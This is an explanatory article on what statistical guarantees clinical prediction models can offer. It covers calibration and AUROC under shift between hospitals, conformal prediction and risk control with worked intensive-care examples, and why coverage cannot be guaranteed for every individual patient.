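# What quantitative safety guarantees clinical prediction models can actually provide

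## What would count as a safety guarantee for a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or trained model that uses a patient's data to estimate a diagnosis, risk or outcome. Some are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper, and others are neural networks that take in thousands of entries from an electronic record. Because a wrong estimate can hurt someone, statisticians have developed methods that give numerical guarantees about these estimates. One of them, conformal prediction, replaces the single prediction with a list of outcomes and bounds how often the true outcome is missing from the list. Researchers have also moved many clinical prediction models between hospitals and measured how well they performed. Those results are also relevant to proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would check general AI systems against a safety specification,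 relative to a model of the world, and provide quantitative assurances.

For example, hospital A trains a model on the records of past intensive care patients. A day after admission, the model uses a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure, blood tests and coma score to estimate the risk that the patient will die before leaving hospital. About 5% of these patients die at hospital A. Hospital B has no model of its own and would like to use A's.

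### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is the model's ability to separate patients who will die from patients who will survive. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not change if a software error halved every predicted risk.

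Probability calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death will die. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, regard calibration as the weak point of prediction models in practice, because decisions often depend on the predicted risk itself. If a doctor suggests a biopsy once the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many needless biopsies. They also describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with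 no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the worsening calibration.

Internal validation tests a model on the same patient population that supplied its training data, while external validation tests it on patients from places or periods that played no part in building it. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) reports both for a model trained on patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care at one Boston hospital. For external validation, the model was applied without retraining to 54,696 stays in 205 other hospitals. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.90 in Boston and 0.81 elsewhere. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, fell from 0.90–0.98 in Boston to 0.72 elsewhere. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. At 0.72,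 and with no other calibration error, about 83% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% die, as do about 6% of patients with a predicted risk of 2%. Underestimating the risk of the second group is probably more worrying, because those are the patients staff would feel safest leaving alone.

### What changes between hospital A and hospital B

Distribution shift is any difference between the patients used to build or calibrate a model and the patients it is applied to. X stands for a patient's recorded characteristics and Y for the outcome.

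Suppose first that hospital B serves an older population. If patients of the same age with the same test results have the same chance of dying in either hospital, this is covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. A model that had learned those chances exactly would stay calibrated at B, even though more patients die there, because it would give the older patients higher risks. Its AUROC could still fall if B's patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. Real models learn the chances only approximately, and they tend to be least reliable for the kinds of patient that hospital A rarely saw.

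Suppose instead that death is twice as common at B, 10% rather than 5%, but the patients who die look like those who die at A and the survivors look like A's survivors. This is called label shift. The AUROC stays the same, but every predicted risk is too low. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of death rise by the same factor, (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 2.1, so a patient with a 20% risk at A has a risk of about 35% at B. Differences this large between hospitals are not unusual. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) uses intensive care records from 179 American hospitals, the middle half of which had death rates from 3.9% to 9.3%.

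Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on patient characteristics, and it need not follow any such simple formula. Doctors at B may treat earlier, so patients with the same readings die less often. Or B may discharge dying patients to a hospice, and its records then count them as having left alive. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* names this as a likely flaw in its own outcome data.

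Differences in how hospitals record data can do the same, even when the patients and their care don't differ. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, exchanged models between a hospital in Dresden and the Boston hospital. For predicting death, the best models had an AUROC of about 0.89 at the hospital where they were trained, and across all models the AUROC fell by 6 to 11.5 points at the other hospital. One cause was the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes. Dresden apparently records room air as 21% for patients who are not on a ventilator, whereas 46% of the Boston patients have no value. A low fraction raised the predicted risk of death in the Boston models and lowered it in the Dresden models.

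Hospitals also differ in which tests they order. Lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was missing for 40% of the Boston patients and 0.3% of the Dresden ones. In the comparison by Uddin and colleagues, Boston recorded a coma score in 99% of stays and the other hospitals in 65%. Missing tests deprive a model of information, but the model can also learn from when tests are ordered. A doctor who orders a test every two hours is worried about the patient, and a model can detect that worry from the timestamps. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) added the timing and frequency of measurements to a Boston model. This improved predictions for later Boston patients but brought no clear benefit across 204 other hospitals, and it made predictions slightly worse when each of those hospitals counted equally. When Pike trained models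 on the many hospitals instead, the benefit did carry over to Boston, so the problem may be learning from a single hospital's habits.

In practice, these shifts occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* defines covariate shift loosely enough that it can change the relationship between patient characteristics and outcome, because an unmeasured factor can affect both. This definition is realistic, but many mathematical results require the stricter one, under which that relationship stays fixed.

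### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose hospital A now wants to offer a guarantee. It sets aside a calibration sample of patients with known outcomes whose data it did not use in training. (Despite the name, this does not test probability calibration.) A statistician uses this sample to set a threshold for how implausible an outcome must look before the method rules it out. Each new patient then gets a prediction set, the outcomes that the method does not rule out. Here the set will usually contain "survives", "dies" or both. The guarantee is that the set contains the true outcome for a new patient at hospital A with probability at least 90%.

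That sentence has several parts, and each can go wrong separately. It bounds coverage, the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true outcome. Other guarantees bound other quantities, such as the average share of a tumour that a scan-reading program misses. The level is 90%, which allows 100 misses a year in a unit with 1,000 patients a year. Here, the probability is taken over the random draw of both the new patient and the calibration sample.

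The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration patients and the new patient would not change their joint distribution. Loosely, someone given all the records in shuffled order could only guess which patient was the new one. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. If the calibration patients came from hospital A, the assumption generally fails for a patient from hospital B, and also for a patient at hospital A some years later if treatment has changed.

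Hospital B can only partly check the assumption. It can compare its patients' ages and blood tests with A's before it knows any outcomes, but this comparison can miss concept shift entirely. Bohlen and colleagues found that albumin, a blood protein, had similar distributions in Dresden and Boston, yet higher albumin was associated with fewer deaths in the Boston models and more deaths in the Dresden models. Detecting such a difference requires outcome data. A test may also fail to detect a difference because it included too few patients.

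A safety guarantee can be of little use even when the theorem behind it is correct. Its assumptions may be false in the hospital using the model, or the quantity it guarantees may matter little to patients.

A high AUROC lacks most of these parts. It measures how well a model ranked a particular set of patients, and it sets no minimum for how well the model will rank patients at the next hospital. Its confidence interval doesn't set one either. Uddin and colleagues report a very narrow interval of 0.804 to 0.813 for their 205 external hospitals, but it describes the uncertainty from sampling patients out of that same pool and ignores the differences between hospitals. When they averaged their models and scored 115 of the hospitals one by one, half of the hospitals fell outside the much wider range of 0.776 to 0.858. Some of that spread is noise, because many hospitals had few deaths.

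Results vary even more across the literature. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care and found external validation for only 84. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in the new hospitals, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. A loss that large would reduce an AUROC of 0.89 to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. More external validations change how surprising a sudden failure would be, but they do not rule it out. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that even good, recent results in tens of varied locations would not fully guarantee that a model works in a new one.

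### How strong is the promise?

Two 90% guarantees can mean very different things. The weakest common form is marginal coverage, or coverage averaged over all patients. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes explicit in its definition that the average also runs over calibration samples. If a thousand copies of hospital A each drew their own random calibration sample, coverage across all the copies together would be at least 90%, but some copies would draw an unlucky sample and have coverage well below that. The real hospital A has only one sample and doesn't know whether it is an unlucky one.

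A stronger guarantee holds with high probability over calibration samples. For instance, it might ensure that at least 95% of calibration samples give coverage of 90% or more. The marginal guarantee does not ensure this, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) discusses formally. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on microscope images of colon tissue. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the calibration many times with fresh samples. With 10 images per sample, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires, but 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images per sample, none fell below 85%.

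Neither form guarantees coverage for any particular kind of patient. At hospital A, where 5% die, a method could predict "survives" for everybody. Its coverage would be 95%, above the target, but it would be wrong about every patient who died. A guarantee for a named group instead requires 90% coverage within that group, which could be patients who die, patients over 80 or patients with no recorded urine output. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage overall, within patient groups and within hospitals as three separate targets, because excess coverage at one hospital can offset a shortfall at another. A patient group can therefore have enough coverage across all hospitals combined but too little at one of them.

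The strongest form is 90% coverage for each patient, or more exactly for every possible combination of recorded characteristics: P(Y in the set | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x. A family at the bedside would most likely understand "90% certain" this way. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) includes such coverage among the goals of an ideal method and explains that standard conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage.

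### The model's output and the patient's outcome

Even a coverage guarantee that held for every patient would ensure only that the model's output includes the actual outcome, not that the patient fares any better. For example, a method that always predicts "survives or dies" has perfect coverage but gives the doctor no information.

The same difficulty applies to more informative predictions. When Uddin and colleagues flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk in the external hospitals, this group included 40% of all the patients who died, and 48% of the group died. They add that these figures do not show that an alert would change care or outcomes. Perhaps the doctors already knew who was in danger, or had nothing further to offer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) separates statistical performance, which includes discrimination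 and calibration, from clinical utility, which takes into account the consequences of wrong decisions. A guarantee about outcomes would have to go further and state, for example, that no more patients die with the model in use than would have died without it. Nobody can observe the same patient under both conditions, so such a guarantee needs assumptions about the effects of treatment, beyond exchangeability between past and future patients.

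## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and how?

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, trains a model on one group of patients and uses another group to set the threshold for including an outcome in a prediction set. On average, these sets contain the true outcome at the stated rate, however bad the model is. But if the model is bad, the sets are of little use to a doctor.

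### From a trained model to a prediction set

Hospital A has a trained model that predicts each patient's risk of death. The statistician needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an outcome looks implausible for a patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the model's probability for the outcome. If the model predicts a 3% risk of death, "survives" scores 0.03 and "dies" scores 0.97.

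The statistician next takes a calibration sample, say 99 patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, computes the score for each patient's actual outcome, and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. For a sample of n patients and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, that is the 90th smallest. A new patient's prediction set contains every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold.

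Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5 of the 99 patients died, and that the model had given them risks of 62%, 41%, 28%, 22% and 9%. Their scores are 0.38, 0.59, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.91. The five survivors with the highest predicted risks had risks of 55%, 44%, 37%, 33% and 30%, so their scores are 0.55, 0.44, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. These are the ten highest scores in the sample, so the lowest of them, 0.30, is the 90th smallest overall and becomes the threshold. A new patient's set then includes "survives" if the predicted risk is at most 30%, and "dies" if it is at least 70%.

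For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, the prediction set contains neither survival nor death, so it is empty. An empty set always counts as a miss, because one of the two must happen. Empty sets appear here because the model is more accurate than the target requires. The outcome it rated more likely was correct for 94 of the 99 patients, but the method needs to cover only 90, so it leaves out both outcomes for patients with predicted risks near 50%.

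With a stricter target, the doubtful patients get both outcomes instead. For 98% coverage, the threshold is the 98th smallest score, 0.78, and every patient with a predicted risk between 22% and 78% gets the set "survives or dies". Zwart (2026) explains in *Conformal Tradeoffs* why the same threshold never produces both empty sets and sets with two outcomes. The scores of the two outcomes add up to 1, so they cannot both be below a threshold under 0.5 or both be above a threshold over 0.5.

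The 90% threshold misses nine of the 99 calibration patients. Six of them have empty sets, which would at least alert a doctor that the prediction is uncertain. The other three died with a set that contained only "survives". The nine misses include all five deaths, which can't be seen from the coverage figure of 90 out of 99. Zwart shows that coverage does not determine how many misses are empty sets and how many are wrong single answers, and recommends counting how often each kind of set occurs with each true outcome in a further sample of patients.

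### Intervals for length of stay

The same method works for a continuous outcome. Suppose a second model predicts how many days a patient will stay in intensive care. The simplest score is the error, measured as the absolute difference between the actual and predicted stay. If the 90th smallest error among the 99 calibration patients is 4 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets an interval from 2 to 10 days.

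Every patient's interval then has the same width, which makes little sense for hospital stays because their length is fairly predictable after routine surgery but not with sepsis. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes scores that adapt the width to the patient. One divides the error by an estimate of the spread of outcomes among similar patients. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, the interval extends 0.9 days either side of the prediction for a patient with an estimated spread of half a day, and 9 days either side for one with a spread of 5 days.

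Another approach, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that predicts a range directly, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the stay. The score is the distance from the actual stay to the nearest end of the range, counted as negative if the stay falls inside. The method then extends both ends of every range by the threshold. If the model predicts 2 to 9 days and the threshold is 1.5 days, the interval becomes 0.5 to 10.5 days. If the threshold is negative, the model's ranges were too wide, and the method narrows them.

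All of these scores give the same coverage guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't help in choosing between them. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise would work as a score. If hospital A scored each outcome with an independent random number, each outcome would enter the set with a probability of about 90%. Roughly 81% of patients would then get a set containing both outcomes, 18% would get a set containing one of them at random, and 1% would get an empty set. The sets would have 90% coverage but give no information about any patient.

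### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof ranks the 99 calibration scores together with a 100th, the new patient's score for the outcome that will actually happen. Nobody knows this score yet, but the prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when that score is no higher than the threshold.

We assume for simplicity that no two of the 100 scores are equal. If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. It is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores exactly when it is in one of the lowest 90 positions. The probability of that is 90/100, so coverage is 90%.

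With n calibration patients and the k-th smallest score as the threshold, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n+1). Setting k to (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, makes coverage at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). For instance, with 100 calibration patients instead of 99, k is 91 and coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. Tied scores can only raise coverage.

The proof uses exchangeability at only one step, to claim that every position is equally likely. It requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy or the distribution of blood tests and outcomes, and the patients don't have to be independent. For example, if a hospital draws 100 patients at random from a finite register and sets one aside as the "new" patient, the draws are slightly dependent because nobody can be drawn twice, but they are still exchangeable.

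The step fails if the calibration patients helped to train the model. A model tends to fit its training data too closely, so these patients' scores would be artificially low, the threshold would be too low, and new patients' scores would exceed it too often. The method splits the data to prevent this. At hospital B, where exchangeability generally fails, the model may make larger errors. A new patient's score is then more likely to rank near the top, and the proof puts no limit on how far coverage can fall.

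The 90% is also an average over all patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) explains why no useful method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of patient without further assumptions.

### How much does one calibration sample matter?

Hospital A has only one calibration set, so its actual coverage may be above or below 90%. For continuous scores, the distribution of that coverage has an exact formula.

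A threshold's coverage is the proportion of future patients who score at or below it. If each of the 99 calibration scores is used as a threshold, the resulting coverages are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chosen threshold's coverage is the 90th smallest of these, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90%, as the ranking argument requires, and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration patients, the distribution is Beta(900, 100) and the standard deviation is about 1 point. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

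This formula assumes that the calibration patients are independent draws from one population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Patients admitted during a single influenza outbreak resemble each other, so 99 of them may provide less information than 99 independent patients.

When a hospital checks its coverage, the result also depends on which patients it happens to check. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) separates this variation from the variation due to the calibration sample. If hospital A calibrates on 99 patients and measures coverage on the next 100, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so finding 86 of the 100 patients covered would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

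Kladny and colleagues, whose colon tissue experiment was described in the previous section, raise a broader objection based on this variation. Because the standard guarantee holds for calibration samples of any size, they worry that clinicians will conclude that size does not matter. They think the guarantee effectively assumes frequent recalibration on new patients, which hospitals cannot do.

The Beta distribution closely matches their main result. With 10 images, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, and coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. Kladny and colleagues observed 19%. With 200 images, the Beta distribution gives about 1.5%, and they observed no cases. So the objection is right about small samples, but the theory of conformal prediction already implies it.

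They also argue that guarantees for a single fixed calibration sample are informative only when the sample is very large, which seems too pessimistic. Hospital A could use the 94th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th. Coverage would then follow a Beta(94, 6) distribution, and about 94% of calibration samples would give coverage of at least 90%. However, average coverage would rise to 94%, so the prediction sets would be larger. The number of patients a hospital needs depends mostly on how much larger it will let those sets be.

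Zwart turns this adjustment into a general rule and tests it in simulations with 100 calibration cases and 100 later ones. With the standard threshold, coverage among the later cases fell below the 90% target in 41% of runs. The adjusted threshold reduced this to 9.6%, close to the 10% Zwart had specified. An older, cruder correction reduced it to 0.04%, but made the sets far larger than necessary.

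A large calibration sample becomes small once a hospital divides it into groups. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for aircraft design, where an expensive dataset may hold few measurements from any one region of the aircraft. At hospital A, only about 50 of the 999 calibration patients died. If the hospital set a separate threshold for deaths, coverage among patients who die would vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

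### From missed outcomes to average loss

Coverage treats every error alike, since an outcome is either in the set or not. This is too crude for many clinical tasks. For example, a program that outlines a polyp on an endoscopy image will rarely match the true outline exactly, so its error is better measured by how much of the polyp it leaves out.

Risk control replaces the miss rate with an average loss. In *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), a program estimates the probability that each pixel in an image belongs to a polyp and marks the pixels above a cutoff. The loss is the share of polyp pixels that the program misses, from 0 to 1. Lowering the cutoff never unmarks a pixel, so the loss cannot rise. The method relies on this property, called monotonicity.

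For each possible cutoff, the calibration rule adds up the losses of the n calibration patients, adds 1 for the new patient as if the program will miss that patient's polyp completely, and divides the total by n+1. The chosen cutoff is the least cautious one at which the result is no more than α. With 99 patients and α = 0.10, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a missed outcome and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

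The proof also extends the ranking argument. Suppose we knew the new patient's loss at every cutoff and chose the least cautious cutoff that kept the average loss over all n+1 patients at or below α. That choice would not depend on which patient was new, so by exchangeability the new patient's expected loss would equal the group's average, which is at most α. The actual rule assumes the new patient has the largest possible loss, so its cutoff is at least as cautious and, by monotonicity, the loss is no higher.

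Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp images pooled from five public datasets. They calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the loss on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With a target of 10%, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. Every split drew its calibration and test images from the same pool, so exchangeability held by design, and the experiment does not test whether the guarantee would hold at a new clinic.

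An average can also hide the errors patients would care about most. A program that outlined nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth entirely would meet the 10% target. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst tenth of scans. This program's loss in the worst tenth is 100%, so a 10% limit on that quantity would rule it out.

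Without monotonicity, the original rule can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker property is enough, namely that the chosen cutoff is stable when one patient is added to or removed from the data.

### A guarantee for the sample the hospital actually has

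Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration samples, so Kladny and colleagues' objection applies to it as well. They exempt risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. The hospital chooses α and δ, and with probability at least 1−δ over calibration samples, the average loss for future patients is at most α.

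For each cutoff, the statistician calculates an upper confidence bound, a value that the true average loss exceeds with probability at most δ. The method picks the least cautious cutoff for which this bound, and the bound at every more cautious cutoff, is below α. Although the method checks many bounds, the probability that it picks a cutoff with a true average loss above α is still at most δ. The true loss only falls as the cutoff becomes more cautious, so it equals α at one borderline cutoff, and the method can pick a cutoff with a higher loss only if the bound fails there.

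Suppose the loss is misses. If the true miss rate were 10%, hospital A would have a 6% chance of seeing five or fewer misses among its 99 patients and a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer. With δ = 0.10, it can therefore allow five misses, which puts the threshold at the 94th smallest score. Conformal risk control would allow nine misses. The limit here is lower because the guarantee covers the hospital's own sample.

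Some losses can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Suppose hospital A wants an alarm for high-risk patients, with at most half of the alarms false. Raising the alarm threshold usually lowers the share of false alarms, but not always. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such losses by testing each candidate threshold. The hospital may use a threshold only if the data reject the null hypothesis that the loss at that threshold exceeds α.

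Testing 20 thresholds gives 20 chances of a false approval, so the method has to correct for this. It can test each threshold at δ/20, or it can fix an order in advance, starting with the threshold most likely to pass, and test each at the full level δ until one fails. The method can also enforce several limits together, such as one on false alarms and one on missed deaths. If no threshold passes, the hospital cannot certify this model at the levels it wanted. Yeh and colleagues note that the correction for multiple tests typically makes the bounds looser than those of methods that rely on monotonicity.

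### The smallest usable samples

These rules also set the minimum number of calibration patients a hospital needs. For conformal risk control with a maximum loss of 1, the rule adds 1 for the new patient even in the best case, where the calibration sample has no loss. It therefore requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α, or n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is at least nine patients at α = 0.10.

Split conformal prediction needs the same minimum number of patients to be useful. With eight calibration patients, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every patient's prediction set contains every possible outcome, and the guarantee is true but useless.

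For risk-controlling prediction sets, suppose again that the calibration sample contains no misses. If the true miss rate were α, the chance of seeing no misses in n patients would be (1−α)ⁿ, and this chance must be no more than δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α), which is 21.9 when α and δ are both 0.10, so the hospital needs 22 patients. One bound that Bates and colleagues derive gives the same minimum for losses between 0 and 1. A simpler bound, which they include only as an illustration, would require 116 patients.

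| Limit on average loss (α) | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling sets, δ = 0.10 | Risk-controlling sets, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

A hospital that calibrates on the minimum number of patients risks either low coverage or unnecessarily large prediction sets. With nine patients and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and coverage falls below 80% for about 13% of calibration samples. With 22 patients and the highest score still as the threshold, coverage almost never falls that low, but it averages close to 96%, so many sets will be larger than the target requires.

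In *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026) used only 20 scans to calibrate a program that outlines the right ventricle of the heart. That is one more than the minimum for a 5% limit on the share of the ventricle it misses. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the marked region with the true one and is 100 for a perfect match. The program scored 83 before calibration. Standard conformal risk control left the score at 83 with a 20% limit, but reduced it to 60 with a 10% limit and to 11 with a 5% limit.

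The score collapses because, with 20 scans and a 5% limit, the program may miss only 0.25% of the ventricle on average in the calibration scans. The method assumes the worst case for the new patient, and that takes up nearly all of the 5%. The calibrated program did include 99.8% of the ventricle, but only by also marking a lot of surrounding tissue. When Gaillochet and colleagues smoothed the program's probabilities across similar pixels before calibration, the score at the 5% limit rose to 50, still far below the 83 of the program without any guarantee.

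## Does the guarantee hold for the individual patient?

At hospital B, where 10% of intensive care patients die, a method that always predicts "survives" would have 90% coverage while missing every death. A less crude method can also reach 90% while missing most deaths, because overall coverage is 0.9 times the coverage among survivors plus 0.1 times the coverage among patients who die. If its sets cover 99% of survivors, covering only 9% of deaths is enough to reach 90% overall.

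The same thing can happen to patients with particular characteristics. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients were 4% of the clinic, 99% coverage among everyone else would keep overall coverage just over 95%.

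### Why no method can promise 90% to every patient

Conditional coverage at every combination of characteristics would rule out such failures. But Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result as saying that a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient. The only exceptions are combinations common enough to recur exactly. If the record held only sex and diabetes, there would be four such combinations and each could have its own threshold, but 20 yes-or-no entries give more than a million combinations.

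Suppose a patient at hospital A is 67.3 years old, has a lactate of 2.41 and differs in some measurement from everyone in the calibration sample. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that the sample then contains no direct information about the spread of outcomes for exactly this kind of patient. Suppose also that a second population is identical to the first, except that patients with almost exactly these values all stay in hospital for 300 days. If such patients are rare enough, a calibration sample from the second population will almost certainly include none of them and will look like a sample from the first. A method that works in both populations must therefore include 300 days in this patient's interval at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to any other number of days, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

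When a model predicts whether a patient will die, by this argument the prediction set must include "survives" at least 90% of the time and "dies" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore include both at least 80% of the time, however healthy the patient looks.

It is usually sensible to assume that patients with a lactate of 2.41 are much like patients with 2.42, but this is an assumption about the distribution. If the distribution is smooth enough in this sense, some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, but they don't guarantee it for every distribution and sample size.

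### Every group above a certain size

Barber and colleagues next tried a weaker target, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to achieve it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Among 1,000 patients, that allows five misses on average, and even if all five fell in one group of 100, coverage in that group would still be 95%.

In general, let α be the permitted miss rate within a group and δ the size of the smallest group. If the overall miss rate is at most αδ, then for any group G with P(G) ≥ δ,

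P(miss | G) = P(miss and in G) / P(G) ≤ αδ / δ = α.

The paper's main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this short lemma, judged by average interval length, even though the lemma looks wasteful because misses will rarely all fall in one group. The difficulty is that "every" group includes ones nobody would think to name, made up of scattered combinations of age, blood tests and everything else. If a method missed 2% of patients, the data could not rule out a group that contained all of them and made up 10% of the population, and a fifth of that group would be missed.

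Raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the interval 43% wider if errors are normally distributed, and it raises the minimum calibration sample from 19 patients to 199. To protect every group that makes up 1% of patients, the hospital would need 99.95% coverage overall and at least 1,999 calibration patients.

### Groups named in advance

A hospital can do much better if it defines the groups in advance. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the hospital divides patients into non-overlapping groups and sets each group's threshold from that group's own calibration patients. The ranking argument then applies within each group.

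The main difficulty with guaranteeing coverage in each group is sample size. With 999 calibration patients, a group that makes up 1% of admissions has about ten, barely above the minimum of nine for a 90% target. Hospital A can therefore use a few age bands, but not age bands crossed with sex, diagnosis and ventilation. Prediction sets grow in groups where the model is poor and may shrink elsewhere, though the change can be small. In one comparison on multi-hospital data, You and colleagues set thresholds according to which measurements were missing, and on average only about 1% of patients got a different set. They also warn that the largest coverage gap observed among many overlapping groups exaggerates the true largest gap, because some groups look bad by chance.

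Outcomes can also define the groups. A new patient's outcome is unknown, but the method can compare each candidate outcome with its own threshold. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this for Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. The threshold for atypical parkinsonism comes only from calibration participants with that diagnosis.

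Applying this to deaths repairs the failure at the start of the section, but some patients then get both outcomes in their set. The earlier sample of 99 patients had five deaths, too few for a 90% threshold, so "dies" would have to go into every set. With 999 patients and 50 deaths, the threshold for "dies" is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores. Suppose this threshold includes "dies" whenever the predicted risk is at least 4%, and the survivors' threshold includes "survives" whenever it is at most 12%. Patients between 4% and 12% get both outcomes, and patients above 12% get only "dies".

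Most of the patients whose set contains only "dies" will probably live. Of the 949 survivors, 94 are above the survivors' threshold of 12%. If 35 of the 50 patients who died are also above it, only 27% of the patients in this group died. The guarantee limits how often the sets miss patients who die, not how often a set containing only "dies" is wrong, and a doctor who confuses the two will be badly misled.

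Guaranteeing a limit on rare, serious errors takes still more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that tests whether the evidence supports a limit on severe errors in clinical actions. The method certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for skin lesions, but could not certify 1% in any of three imaging settings. After correction for the number of claims tested, certifying 1% would have required more severe cases than the datasets contained, even if no errors had been observed.

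Mondrian groups cannot overlap, which is awkward for a woman of 82 on a ventilator, who belongs to several groups a hospital might care about. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès deal with this in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*. They start from the fact that exact 90% coverage for every patient is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y in the set} − 0.9)] = 0 for every function f,

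where the indicator is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Each f is a way of weighting patients. A constant f gives marginal coverage, and an f that is 1 for ventilated patients and 0 for others gives coverage among ventilated patients. The hospital picks a limited class of functions, and the method fits a threshold that varies with the patient's characteristics, so that coverage holds for every weighting in the class. Smooth weights, such as one that rises with age, extend the guarantee to populations that differ from the calibration sample in that particular way.

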